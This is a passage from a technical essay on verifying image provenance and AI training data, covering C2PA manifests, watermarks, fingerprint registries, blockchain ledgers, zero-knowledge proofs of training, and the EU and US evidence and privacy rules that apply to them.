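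The test was small and used fresh files whose marks nobody had tried to remove. The results were worse for content already in circulation. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 posts by hand. Some of these posts came from searches for sensitive topics such as war and floods, and among them the researchers identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label.

A platform can also read a manifest, label the picture and then delete the manifest. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own uploads, they found that the platforms had stripped most of the original marks. The exceptions were marks that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools can detect, such as Google's SynthID watermark. TikTok consistently attached a new C2PA record of its own label, and some downloads from YouTube also contained C2PA data.

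All these tests used AI-generated content, so they don't directly measure what happens to a signed photograph. But a platform that discards manifests while processing uploads would presumably discard the agency's manifest too. The protest picture wouldn't get a label, because it isn't AI-generated.

### Looking up a picture by its appearance

If the record doesn't stay in the file, a service can keep a copy and let people search for it using the picture. C2PA calls such a store a manifest repository and expects several to emerge, perhaps including one run by a group of broadcasters. It suggests that a blockchain could protect the integrity of these repositories.

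A repository can expose a false manifest. If someone strips the agency's manifest from the protest picture a few years later and signs the picture as this week's news, a fingerprint search will find the agency's manifest with its earlier timestamp. However, the same search could undo the protection of clean-slate stamping. If the agency removed the photographer's location from the published manifest but the repository kept a fuller one, anyone with the picture could find the location. C2PA therefore recommends that creators be able to remove entries or choose which ones the public can search.

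*DECORAIT* (Balan, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes a registry of this kind, built on a local Ethereum network so that artists could allow or refuse AI training. When an artist registers a picture, a neural network turns it into a fingerprint of 256 numbers. The network has learned to give similar numbers to a picture and its altered copies, and different numbers to other pictures. A smart contract compares the fingerprint with the centres of 25 groups and passes it to the contract for the nearest group. That contract records the fingerprint in the blockchain's event log, along with the address of the picture's C2PA manifest.

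Before training, the developer fingerprints each collected picture and searches the nearest group on an ordinary server, since searching on the blockchain would be too slow. A second neural network compares the picture region by region with the closest candidates to determine whether any is a true match. If one is, the developer reads its manifest to see whether the artist allows training.

In a test with half a million pictures, dividing them into 25 groups cut the search time from 46 to 2.5 milliseconds. It also lowered accuracy on edited pictures from 92.3% to 89.1%, because an edit can put a fingerprint in the wrong group. In a later test with a million pictures, DECORAIT took about 4 milliseconds per search and found every unedited picture and 91.2% of the edited ones. A developer with edited copies of a million registered pictures would therefore miss about 88,000 of them. For this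 test, Balan and colleagues mention edits that add noise or change size, quality or format. They don't mention the data company's crop, although they did train the network on random crops.

The cost of registration is less clear. For the cheaper versions of DECORAIT, Balan and colleagues report average costs of 200,000 gas to ingest an image and 15 million gas when a user adds one. They don't explain the difference, which may come from comparing the new fingerprint with every group on the blockchain. At a gas price of 1 gwei and December's ether price of about $1,400, registering an image would cost $0.28 or $21, and registering a million images would cost $280,000 or $21 million.

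*Provenance of AI-Generated Images* (Sharma, Carvalho and Bhunia, 2025) made registration cheaper by keeping the fingerprints in an ordinary database and storing only a hash of each one on Ethereum. Storing the hash as a number used an average of 36,207 gas, or about 5 cents at the same prices, while storing it as text used 97,667 gas.

In a test on 9,000 AI-generated images, the best fingerprinting model found the right original 99.94% of the time after the images were shrunk from 512 to 128 pixels a side, and 88.44% of the time after a heavy blur. The test didn't include cropping.

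The blockchain part worked less well. Sharma and colleagues tried to register 14,000 hashes on a public test network, but only some were registered because many transactions failed. As a result, many uploaded images matched a fingerprint in the database but failed the blockchain check.

The paper also describes this check in two ways. In one, the contract checks for a hash of the uploaded picture's fingerprint. Even a slight edit to the picture can change that hash completely, so this version has the same weakness as hard bindings. In the other, the contract checks for a hash of the matching fingerprint from the database. This confirms that somebody registered that fingerprint, but only the database's similarity search connects it to the uploaded picture.

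### Wrong matches in a large registry

The retrieval tests of both systems used edited copies of pictures that were already in the collection. They measured how often the search found the right original, not how often an unregistered picture matched something by mistake. Such mistakes become more common as a registry grows. Suppose that a fingerprint comparison wrongly accepts one in a million pairs of unrelated pictures. In a registry with a billion entries, the expected number of wrong matches for each query is

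$$10^{9} \times 10^{-6} = 1{,}000$$

If the original is registered, it is one of about 1,001 candidates. The service could return just the closest match, but that match will be wrong whenever the original isn't registered.

Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse (2025), in *Content ARCs*, propose using registries to license pictures for AI training and pay their owners. They warn against relying on the International Standard Content Code, whose image fingerprints have only 64 bits. If the codes were random, the chance that at least two of *n* pictures had the same one would be about

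$$1 - e^{-n^2/2^{65}}$$

which reaches 50% at about 5 billion pictures. This sounds worse than it is, because it covers every possible pair in the collection. A single query has only about a 3 in 10 billion chance of exactly matching one of 5 billion random codes.

The real difficulty is that the search has to accept codes that are slightly different, or it won't find edited copies. If it accepts a difference of up to 8 bits, the number of codes that count as a match is

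$$\sum_{i=0}^{8} \binom{64}{i} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{9}$$

In a registry of 5 billion random codes, a query would match about 1.4 by chance, so it would typically return at least one wrong picture. Real pictures would produce more false matches, because similar scenes get similar codes. Balan and colleagues say that neural-network fingerprints perform better but are hard to turn into an open standard, because the technology changes quickly and each fingerprint depends on a particular trained network. Registries that use different networks can't search one another's fingerprints.

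A second check that wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the remaining candidates would cut the 1,000 wrong matches per query to an average of 0.1, which is still 100,000 across the developer's million pictures. The actual number would probably be higher, because the candidates that pass the first check are those that most resemble the query. DECORAIT's second network also uses image features that the first one produces, so the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A human reviewer is more independent but much slower.

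C2PA describes a better method for pictures with a watermark. The watermark contains an identifier that leads to one manifest, and the software compares the picture's fingerprint with the one in that manifest. The one-in-a-million error rate then applies to a single comparison instead of a billion. The comparison also detects when someone has copied the agency's watermark onto another picture. The method doesn't work for pictures that the agency released without a watermark, or for copies from which someone has removed it.

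### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A manifest and a watermark can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers generated 500 images and hid a 256-bit watermark in each to mark it as AI-generated. They then signed two versions of every image, one with a manifest that named the generator and gave AI as the source, and one with a manifest that recorded only that the image had been edited in a photo editor.

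Both signatures were valid. Content Credentials Verify, a public website for checking manifests, displayed the second version as human-edited and didn't mention AI. Its only warning was that it didn't recognise the researchers' certificate, which a certificate from a recognised authority would have avoided. The researchers broke no cryptography and left the watermark in place, but the website doesn't check for watermarks.

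Nemecek and colleagues say that the C2PA standard allows a signer to leave out the AI source. C2PA's guidance is stricter than this suggests. Every standard manifest must record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. The misleading manifest recorded neither, but the website accepted it. A more careful forger could also save the image without a manifest, open it in an editor and truthfully record that the editor had opened an existing file.

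Their remedy is to check both signals and compare the results:

| Valid manifest | AI watermark | Result of the joint check |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence either way |
| No | Yes | Evidence of AI generation, but no history |
| Yes | No | The manifest is the only evidence |
| Yes, and it discloses AI generation | Yes | The two agree |
| Yes, but it doesn't disclose AI generation | Yes | The two contradict each other |

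The software treats a watermark as present if it recovers more than 75% of the 256 bits correctly. Images with no watermark averaged 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. If each bit recovered from an unmarked image is in fact an independent random guess, the image's chance of passing 75% is far below one in a trillion, so false alarms should be much rarer than with fingerprints. Watermarked images stayed above 90% after compression, a 10% crop or a simulated screenshot. The joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

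The perfect score partly reflects favourable conditions. The researchers controlled both the signing and the detection, and they used a single, very robust watermark. They also tested no images that had a valid manifest but no watermark, like the agency's photograph. If a weaker watermark doesn't survive editing, the joint check finds no contradiction and doesn't flag the false manifest.

A contradiction also doesn't show which signal is wrong. Researchers have copied some watermarks from one image to another, so a politician's supporters could add an AI watermark to the real protest picture to discredit it. The developer can discard every picture with conflicting signals, but a newsroom or a court would have to investigate further.

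Tools that can check both a file's C2PA manifest and its watermark are becoming easier to get. Indicator reports that Google's Gemini app, which could already detect Google's SynthID watermark, can now check for C2PA manifests too. OpenAI's images now contain both. Users still have to notice when the two results conflict.

### What a missing record shows

A missing record shows very little by itself. A picture without one could be a signed photograph that lost its record on a social network, a photograph from an old camera, or the output of a generator that adds no marks. Nemecek and colleagues cite an earlier survey of AI image generators, in which only 38% had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-type labelling.

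Stripping removes most of the evidence that a missing signature might otherwise provide. In the earlier example where half of all photographs and 1% of generated pictures had a valid signature, the odds were about 2 to 1 that an unsigned picture was AI-generated. Now suppose that 90% of signed pictures lose their manifests before anyone checks them. About 95% of photographs and 99.9% of generated pictures then arrive without a signature, and the odds fall to

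$$\frac{0.999}{0.95} \approx 1.05$$

to 1, which is almost even.

The developer also can't treat the lack of a recorded refusal as permission. In Content ARCs, Balan and colleagues note that the lack of an opt-out flag in a photograph's ordinary metadata doesn't imply consent. A failed registry search doesn't imply it either, because the owner may never have registered the photograph, or an edit may have prevented a match.

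A missing record is informative only when there is a good reason to expect one. If the data company's contract requires it to send every picture directly to the developer with a manifest, and a picture arrives without one, a social network can't have removed the manifest. The developer can reject the picture and ask the data company what happened, whereas there is usually nobody to ask about a scraped picture.

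## Can verification cover everything that goes into a generative model?

Suppose the data company keeps to its contract and every picture reaches the developer with a complete, valid record. The developer then removes duplicates and blurred shots, merges the rest into a training set, converts the pictures into numbers and trains the model on them. Balan and colleagues found ways to verify the start and end of this process. Cameras and agencies can sign original pictures, and researchers can prove that a small model was trained correctly. But hardly anyone proves that the selection, filtering and conversion in between were done correctly.

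The developer could exploit this gap by adding 200,000 scraped pictures while merging the deliveries, then producing a valid proof that it trained its model on the resulting set.

### Linking each step to the next

Balan and colleagues propose closing the gap with a chain of commitments. At each step, a company checks the commitment from the step before, does its own work, commits to the result and proves that it did all this correctly. ZK-IMG already links edits to a single picture this way. In the running example, the full chain would look like this:

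| Step | Starts from | What the company proves | New commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop and resize | $C_0$, the signed original | The small picture is a correct crop and reduction of the original | $C_1$, the small picture |
| Label | $C_1$ | The pixels are the same and the company added this label | $C_2$, the labelled picture |
| Filter and merge | $C_2$ and about a million others | Every picture in the set came from a listed delivery and passed the filter | $C_3$, the training set |
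| Train | $C_3$ | The stated program turned this set into this model | $C_4$, the model |
| Generate | $C_4$ and a prompt | This model made this picture from this prompt | $C_5$, the generated picture |

An outsider could check all five proofs without seeing the original picture, the rest of the training set or the model's weights. But if the developer can't supply the third proof, nothing connects $C_2$ to $C_3$, so the remaining proofs don't link the agency's picture to the model.

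A single proof of the whole process would be worse than separate proofs, because engineers would have to redesign it for each type of model and data, and the developer would have to prove the training again for every picture the model generated. Separate proofs avoid these problems, but they have to be consistent with each other. Proof systems for training and for generation often round numbers differently, so the model in one proof may not exactly match the model in the next.

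### Proving how a company prepared the data

Part of the missing third proof already exists. Balan and colleagues describe work by Singh and others on proofs for basic table operations, including filtering, sorting and joining. The developer could use a join to match its list of pictures with a list of licences, and a filter to drop any picture without a valid licence.

Sorting helps to remove duplicates. Comparing every pair among a million pictures would take about 500 billion comparisons. If the developer sorts the pictures' hashes first, identical ones end up next to each other, and 999,999 comparisons are enough. It also has to prove that the sorted list *b* contains the same hashes as the original list *a*. A standard method is to check that

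$$\prod_{i}(z - a_i) = \prod_{i}(z - b_i)$$

at a random number *z*. If the developer had swapped even one hash, the two sides would almost certainly differ. However, this finds only exact copies, not two versions of the protest picture saved at different quality.

Another system, ezDPS, proves that two common methods of condensing data, the discrete wavelet transform and principal component analysis, were carried out correctly. It is designed for inference (running a finished model on new data), so it doesn't show how a training set was assembled.

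Filters that use AI are harder to verify. If a neural network decides which pictures are blurred or indecent, the developer has to prove that it ran the network correctly on each picture. In one benchmark that Balan and colleagues cite, the fastest proof system took about 50 seconds for a network with 15 million parameters (adjustable numbers). At that speed, a million pictures would take 19 months on one machine. These proofs would show that every picture in the training set passed the filter, but the developer would also have to prove the rejections to show that it hadn't thrown out suitable pictures.

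A JPEG is compressed, and the model trains on the decompressed pixels, so the proof has to cover even the decompression that happens when the file is opened.

### Proving the training

A model learns through a long series of small updates. In each one, the developer's software runs the model on a batch of examples, measures its errors, calculates how each weight contributed to them and adjusts the weights. In the simplest form,

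$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t, B_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the list of weights, $B_t$ the batch, $L$ the error and $\eta$ the size of the adjustment. The developer has to prove the whole calculation and show that the batch came from the committed set. Proof systems use whole numbers, so the software replaces decimals with scaled integers. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, it proves that each input and output appear together in a public table.

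VeriML, an early system, reduces the work by proving only randomly chosen updates. For a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, Balan and colleagues report that a proof took 16.7 seconds, about 11 times as long as the 1.523 seconds for the training calculation. Checking the proof took 1.231 seconds, only slightly faster than repeating the calculation, but the proof was still useful for keeping the data private.

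Later systems proved every update. *zkDL* (2023) describes its system as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Proving each update took less than a second for a network with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, another system, took 882 seconds per update for an image classifier of about the same size. At that rate, a run of 10,000 updates would take 102 days to prove. Kaizen's proofs build on one another, so a checker needs only the last one, which takes 130 milliseconds to verify.

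ZKAudit adds a second stage. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes it, the developer first commits to its data and model and proves the training. An auditor can then request the result of any calculation on them, with a proof that the result is correct. For small models, Balan and colleagues put the cost of a copyright audit at $108. A full counterfactual audit, which examines how things would have turned out under different conditions, costs far more, at $8,456.

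### Fine-tuning larger models

Proofs for larger models mostly cover fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model with some further training. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices beside them:

$$y = (W + BA)x$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together contain 65,536, so there are 256 times fewer numbers to update.

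The proof still has to cover $W$, because the model uses it in every calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports how long such proofs took for a language model with 7 billion parameters. Proving that the software had used the committed weights took about 11.5 seconds per update, however long the text was. The same kind of proof for the intermediate results took 6.2 seconds with 64 tokens (pieces of words) and 54.6 seconds with 2,048.

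*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented the system behind these measurements, now called VeriLoRA. It proves LoRA updates for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues list proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per update, roughly 1,000 times as long as the update itself. Checking is also slow, taking 14% to 31% as long as proving.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines the proofs for all the updates into one of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. It reports that each update took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove. The largest collection had 200,000 examples, or about 3,000 updates, so proving them one after another would take 14 to 26 hours. The scaled integers and other approximations raised a standard measure of the model's error in predicting text by 2% to 3%.

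This design could help the agency, which suspects the developer of using more pictures than it pays for. Each entry in the developer's Merkle tree covers an example, its source and its licence. The developer can prove that it stayed within a quota, such as 10,000 of the agency's pictures in each pass through the data, without revealing which ones it used. However, the proof relies on the source labels, so any of the agency's pictures that the developer lists under another supplier's name won't count towards the quota.

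Akgül and colleagues also leave data preparation unverified. Their records include a hash of the preprocessing code but don't prove that the developer ran this code on the data.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer proves how well a finished model scores on test data instead of proving any of its training. The developer commits to the model before an auditor picks the test data, so it can't tune the model to the test. Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, which they calculated by adding up measurements of separate operations. The proof doesn't depend on how long the training took, but it also doesn't directly show what the developer trained the model on.

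| System | Model | Parameters | What the developer proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Eight-layer network | 10 million | One training update | Under 1 second |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier | 3.5 million | One training update | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | Image classifier | 10.1 million | One training update | 882 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Language model | Not reported | One fine-tuning update | 16.8–31.2 seconds |
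| VeriLoRA | Language models | 3–13 billion | One fine-tuning update | 122–249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Language models | 1.1–13 billion | The finished model's score | 41–131 seconds |

The times come from different machines and security settings, so they give only a rough comparison.

The leading American companies generally don't publish the size of their models, but some Chinese developers do. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, 77 times as many as the largest model in the table. Image generators are usually smaller. FLUX.1, an open model from 2024, has 12 billion parameters, so size alone might not stop the developer in the running example.

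Training time is a bigger obstacle. If proving takes 1,000 times as long as training, proving a one-month run would take 83 years on the same hardware, or one month on 1,000 times as much hardware. That ratio comes from fine-tuning and may differ when the developer updates every weight.

### Cheaper records of training

Most companies would settle for something less expensive. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies on making AI development accountable. One system, HvCoSS, hashes the parts of a dataset, the preprocessing scripts, the training settings and the finished weights into a Merkle structure, and puts the root on a ledger. This exposes later changes to the files, but the root would still be valid if a developer registered a dataset along with a script that was never used to make it.

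The studies concentrated on the later stages of development. The review counted 34 on deploying models and only one on labelling data. The word "protest" therefore comes from labelling, one of the least studied steps.

An ordinary Merkle tree can detect that someone changed a label but may not pinpoint which one, because software often divides files into fixed-size blocks. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) ties each hash to a specific row and column, or to a named part of a model. If someone changed "protest" to "riot" in a table of a million labels, the check would identify that entry.

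The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) covers the training itself. After each update or at chosen checkpoints, the developer records which documents were in the batch and commits to the new weights. The design does not prove that the update was correct. Its Merkle tree is built from document IDs, so if an ID is a name and not a hash of the contents, the developer could replace the document without changing the ID.

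*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system meant to tell people what happened to their own data. It logs whether each example was for training or testing, when the software used it and with which version of the model. It combines the logs in a Merkle tree and regularly posts the root to a blockchain. A person in the protest picture could ask for the entries about them and check these against the root. Chen and colleagues tested FG-Trac on a standard image network and a model for medical data, and it didn't make either less accurate.

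The developer's own software writes the logs, so if the developer turns off logging for one batch, the blockchain will store an incomplete history.

Repeating part of the training is a stronger check. *OVIG* (2026) has the developer put Merkle roots of the starting model and the dataset on a blockchain before training starts. It also fixes the data order, random seeds and other settings in advance, so a committee can reconstruct any batch and repeat the update. The committee needs access to the data, which a developer may not want to give.

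### Showing that nothing else went in

The agency can use a Merkle proof to confirm that its picture was in the declared training set, but the proof doesn't rule out a second, undeclared set. This gap, called the completeness problem, matters most to people whose work the developer used without declaring it.

A full proof of training solves part of it. If the developer proves every update from the starting weights to the released model, and every batch came from the committed set, there is no room for an undeclared batch. This depends on several conditions:

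- The starting weights must be free of undeclared data. Otherwise, the developer could train on scraped pictures first and call the result its starting point. A developer that trains from scratch can avoid suspicion by generating the starting weights from a public random seed. Akgül and colleagues start from a public model, so their proof doesn't cover whatever went into that model.
- The released model must be the one in the proof. If customers can reach the model only through a website, they need a further proof for each output.
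- The declared data must have an honest history. The developer could train another model on scraped pictures, use it to generate a million new ones and declare only those. The proof of training would be valid, but the scraped pictures would still have influenced the final model.

The last condition also limits Atlas, because its records start only at the first attested step.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to detect undeclared data without computing a full proof. At every update, the software hashes the batch and computes a short summary of the weights by multiplying them by a fixed matrix. It links these entries in a chain and repeats a random sample of updates to check whether the declared data produces the next set of weights. If the developer secretly alters a few weights between updates, the summary changes. To keep the summary unchanged, the developer would have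 to alter many weights at once, which is easier to catch when the software repeats an update.

If the software repeats each update with probability *p*, the chance that it repeats at least one of *k* dishonest updates is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With *p* at 1%, the chance of detection is 95% for 300 dishonest updates but only 1% for a single one. The method is therefore good at finding large amounts of hidden data, but a developer that hid the agency's picture in one batch would probably not be caught.

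In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, Liu and Sharma's system detected nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace enough data to poison a model. It slowed training of the largest model by at most 19% and used up to 11% more memory. When the checker has both the model and the training data, the system can catch developers who used undeclared data or falsely claim to have left something out. If the checker has only the model, the system can detect only the use of undeclared data.

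The system relies on two strong assumptions, that the checker has a trusted copy of the starting state and that the developer cannot forge the output of the program that signs the record. That program runs on the developer's own computer, where the fast version protects it by disguising its code. A zero-knowledge proof of what the program did would be safer but slower.

Liu and Sharma compared their system with a 2023 method by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, which relies on a language model briefly fitting examples unusually well just after training on them. A checker can use this effect to test whether the model was trained on the declared data in roughly the declared order. But a model also trained on undeclared data still shows the effect for the declared data, and the method often missed such additions.

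Even a complete list may not settle whether the agency's picture is on it. If the developer sorts the hashes before building its Merkle tree, it can prove that a hash is absent by revealing the two neighbouring hashes that would have been on either side. With about a million files, the Merkle proofs for those two neighbours take 1,280 bytes in total. However, the developer may have trained on a recompressed copy, which would have a different hash. ZKAudit's second stage could in principle search the committed pictures for ones similar to the agency's, with the same risk of false matches as any other fingerprint search.

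An auditor could also use the scoring method from Liang and colleagues to test how well a model predicts a particular example. An unusually good score suggests that the model memorised the example, but Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that such tests can't reliably show whether an example was in the training data.

### What a verified training set says about the output

Suppose the developer solves all these problems and proves that it trained the model only on genuine, licensed photographs. An advertiser asks for an image of a protest outside the town hall last Tuesday, and the model produces a convincing crowd at an event that never took place, even though every proof in the chain is valid. The model learned what protests look like and can combine that knowledge into scenes nobody photographed.

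The proofs also don't identify which pictures shaped the result. FG-Trac estimates this with a method called TracInCP, which uses copies of the model saved at several checkpoints during training. For a training example $s_j$ and an output or test example $s_i$, the score is

$$I(s_j \rightarrow s_i) = \sum_{c} \nabla \ell(\theta_c, s_i) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_c, s_j)$$

where $\theta_c$ is the set of weights at checkpoint *c* and $\ell$ is the model's error on an example. Each gradient describes how the weights would have to change to affect that error. If the two gradients point the same way, training on $s_j$ also improves the model on $s_i$, and the score goes up. If they point in opposite directions, the score goes down.

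With ten checkpoints and a million training pictures, explaining one output takes 10 million gradients for the training pictures alone, about as many as ten full passes through the training set. The result is still an estimate, based on only a few points in the training process. FG-Trac puts the scores in its Merkle tree so that the developer can't change them later without detection, but this doesn't make them more accurate.

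EKILA, a framework that Balan, Agarwal and colleagues presented in 2023, uses attribution to pay artists. It finds the training images that a generated image most resembles and divides the credit among them. It combines this attribution with C2PA manifests and blockchain tokens for ownership and rights, so that artists can state whether they consent to training and can receive royalties when their work contributes to an image.

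Resemblance is much easier to measure than influence, but basing royalties on it can reward the wrong person. Suppose two photographers stood side by side at the protest and the developer trained on both their pictures. A generated image may look slightly more like one of them because of a placard in the foreground, even if the model would have produced almost the same image without that picture. The model may also have learned how crowds and buildings look from thousands of ordinary street scenes that don't closely resemble anything it generates, and their photographers would get little or nothing. A smart contract could divide the royalties exactly according to the resemblance scores, but it couldn't verify that the scores were fair.

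## Can a permanent record satisfy courts, regulators and privacy law?

Suppose the agency sues the developer over royalties it thinks are too low and submits its ledger entries as evidence. Meanwhile, someone in the protest picture asks all three companies to delete it. The permanence of the entries makes them better evidence but the deletion request much harder to meet.

### What a court will presume

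The EU's regulation on electronic identity and signatures, eIDAS, has specific rules on ledgers as evidence. Under Article 45k, published on EUR-Lex, a court can't reject a ledger solely because it is electronic or lacks official approval. If the ledger is "qualified", the court must also presume that its entries are unaltered and in the right chronological order, unless the other side proves otherwise.

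If the data company labelled the picture "riot" and later added a correction, the court would presume that the "riot" label came first, but not that there had been a riot.

Qualified timestamps and archives have similar legal effects. Anchorify's vendor guide, *eIDAS Qualified Timestamps*, explains that a qualified timestamp shifts the burden of proof to whoever disputes it.

| Qualified service | What an EU court presumes |
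|---|---|
| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate and the data is unchanged |
| Archive | The data is unchanged and comes from its stated origin |
| Ledger | The entries are in the right order and unchanged |

The legal presumption for the ledger covers the order of entries but not their dates, so a timestamp would be better evidence that the agency had the picture by a particular day.

Only approved companies, called qualified trust service providers, can run a qualified ledger. Bitcoin and Ethereum don't meet this condition, because anyone may help run them. *eIDAS*, from iGrant.io, reproduces the European Commission's technical requirements, which have been in force since January 2026. These include linking entries with SHA-256 or a stronger hash and having signatures from the people who submit them. A provider doesn't have to use a distributed ledger, and extra standards apply if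 it does. One approved company with a hash-linked log could therefore earn the same presumption as a consortium with a blockchain.

Chinese courts were early to accept evidence recorded on public blockchains. In June 2018, the Hangzhou Internet Court decided a copyright case between Huatai Yimei, a media company, and Daotong Technology, which had published an article without permission. An evidence service had captured the web page and its source code, hashed them and put the hashes on the Bitcoin and Factom blockchains. The court examined whether the service was independent of Huatai Yimei, how it had captured the page and whether the hashes matched. It accepted the evidence and found infringement.

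Since August 2021, rules from China's Supreme People's Court have let judges presume that nobody altered data after it was recorded on a blockchain, provided that the data passes a technical check. If the other side gives good reason to doubt that the data was authentic before it was recorded, the court has to examine where it came from. The presumption therefore covers only the period after recording, which is also the only period in which sceptics think a blockchain can protect data.

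American federal courts have no special rule for blockchains. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, explain that Rule 901 requires only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what a party claims. Rules 902(13) and 902(14) let a party authenticate the output of an electronic process, or data copied from a device, with a written certification instead of a live witness. An expert could certify that the hash of the agency's file matches the hash in the ledger entry. Vermont has gone further since 2016 by presuming that a properly certified blockchain record is authentic and correctly dated, but its statute expressly excludes the truth of the contents from that presumption.

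A party can also succeed without any signature. The International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relied heavily on unsigned videos from social media.

### Putting a number on the evidence

Courts don't usually say how reliable a technical check has to be. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose admitting evidence under Rule 901 if its likelihood ratio is at least 10, meaning that the result is at least ten times as likely to occur when the claim is true as when it is false.

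The benchmark starts with 12,000 images, sound clips and videos from six generators, each altered in six ways to produce 72,000 samples. It tests C2PA signatures and three watermarks, but no blockchain. The table shows how many files each method detected at a rate of one false alarm per thousand.

| What happened to the file | C2PA signature | Best single watermark | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
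| Nothing | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Compression, cropping or social-network processing | 0% | 86.2% | 92.1% |
| Another AI model redrew it | 0% | 67.1% | 78.4% |
| Someone attacked the watermark | 0% | 24.3% | 41.3% |

They conclude that the combined system is good enough for an American court in the first three rows and open to challenge in the fourth. However, this doesn't follow from their own formula, which gives each check a score $s_i$ and a weight $w_i$ and combines them as

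$$L = 1 - \prod_i (1 - w_i s_i)$$

For courts, the weights are 0.6 for the signature, 0.3 for the watermark and 0.1 for a zero-knowledge proof of which model made the file. If all three checks are perfect, then

$$L = 1 - (0.4 \times 0.7 \times 0.9) = 0.748$$

The decision procedure calculates the likelihood ratio from this as $L/(1-L)$, which is about 3, so it would reject every file, including an untouched one that passed every check. Under the ordinary definition of a likelihood ratio, a positive result would easily pass, since even in the last row the ratio is 0.413 divided by 0.001, or 413.

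The detection rates may also be unreliable. The paper lists Sora and Veo 2 among generators with publicly available checkpoints, but OpenAI and Google offered them as online services and kept the weights private. Two of the three watermarks have to be built into the random noise a model starts from, and it isn't clear how outsiders could have done that. The number of test files is also uncertain, because the method sets aside 2,400, or 800 of each type, but the results table reports 2,000 of each.

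Most of this would be irrelevant to the agency's lawsuit even if the results were better. The benchmark tests whether a tool can recognise marked AI output, but the agency wants to prove that a photograph was in a training set. A Merkle proof is much more direct evidence of that.

### What the AI Act asks developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act covers both a model's training data and its output. Under Article 50, providers of generative systems must mark the output in a machine-readable way, and anyone who uses these systems to make deepfakes must disclose it. *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights*, by Marks & Clerk, a law firm that advises on these rules, gives the beginning of August 2026 as the date these requirements take effect.

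The Act doesn't prescribe one technology. Its recital 133 mentions watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logs and fingerprints as possible techniques. Drafts of the accompanying code of practice centred on signed metadata and watermarks, with logs and fingerprints as supplements. A developer could use a blockchain for the logs, but the Act doesn't require one.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's template, providers must name their main data sources, including the largest websites by amount of scraped content, but they don't have to list every file. They need to describe licensed collections only in general terms.

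So even if the developer's model counts as general-purpose, its summary probably won't show whether the protest picture was in the training set. The developer also doesn't have to prove that the summary is complete. The agency could answer its question much better with the provenance graph, but the developer can comply with the Act without building one.

### Why deletion is difficult

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, often gives people the right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions such as data that someone needs for a lawsuit. A recognisable face is personal data, and so is a ledger entry that can be linked to the person shown. The three companies can delete their copies of the picture, but they can't make the thousands of strangers who hold copies of the Ethereum ledger delete an entry.

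The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July. The EDPB rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law. If a company can't delete an entry, it must be able to anonymize it, and it must plan for this before it records any data. Otherwise, it may have to delete the whole blockchain. The EDPB also wants companies to prefer permissioned blockchains, where it is easier to determine who is responsible, and to consider whether they need a blockchain at all.

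Some commenters on the draft guidelines thought they would "ban Bitcoin". The EDPB (2026) replied that these commenters had misread them. It also rejected the idea that a blockchain's permanence overrides the GDPR, and refused to exempt wallet addresses that can identify someone.

Corrections are easier than deletions. If the data company wrongly labels a named person a rioter, a later entry cancelling the label may sometimes be enough, according to the EDPB. In other cases the law may require the company to erase the original label.

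The same conflict applies to qualified ledgers. The Commission's requirements define a final record as one that "cannot be modified or removed", but the introduction to the same regulation, reproduced in Europalov's *eIDAS-forordningen*, confirms that the GDPR applies and refers to the EDPB's guidelines. A provider can comply with both the requirements and the GDPR only if the permanent part contains nothing that will identify anyone after a deletion.

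### Guessing what a hash hides

The usual answer is to store only a hash on the blockchain and keep the picture and personal details elsewhere. But as with the data company's labels, a plain hash hides little if there are few possible inputs to try. Suppose a protester agrees to the use of the picture, and the data company records the consent as a hash of the protester's phone number. Nine unknown digits give a billion possible numbers. A modern graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so anyone with such a card could find the number in about a second.

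The remedy is again to hash the data together with a long random number, known as a salt. With a 128-bit salt, even someone who already suspects the right phone number has to try up to 2<sup>128</sup> salts to confirm it. At a billion a second, that would take

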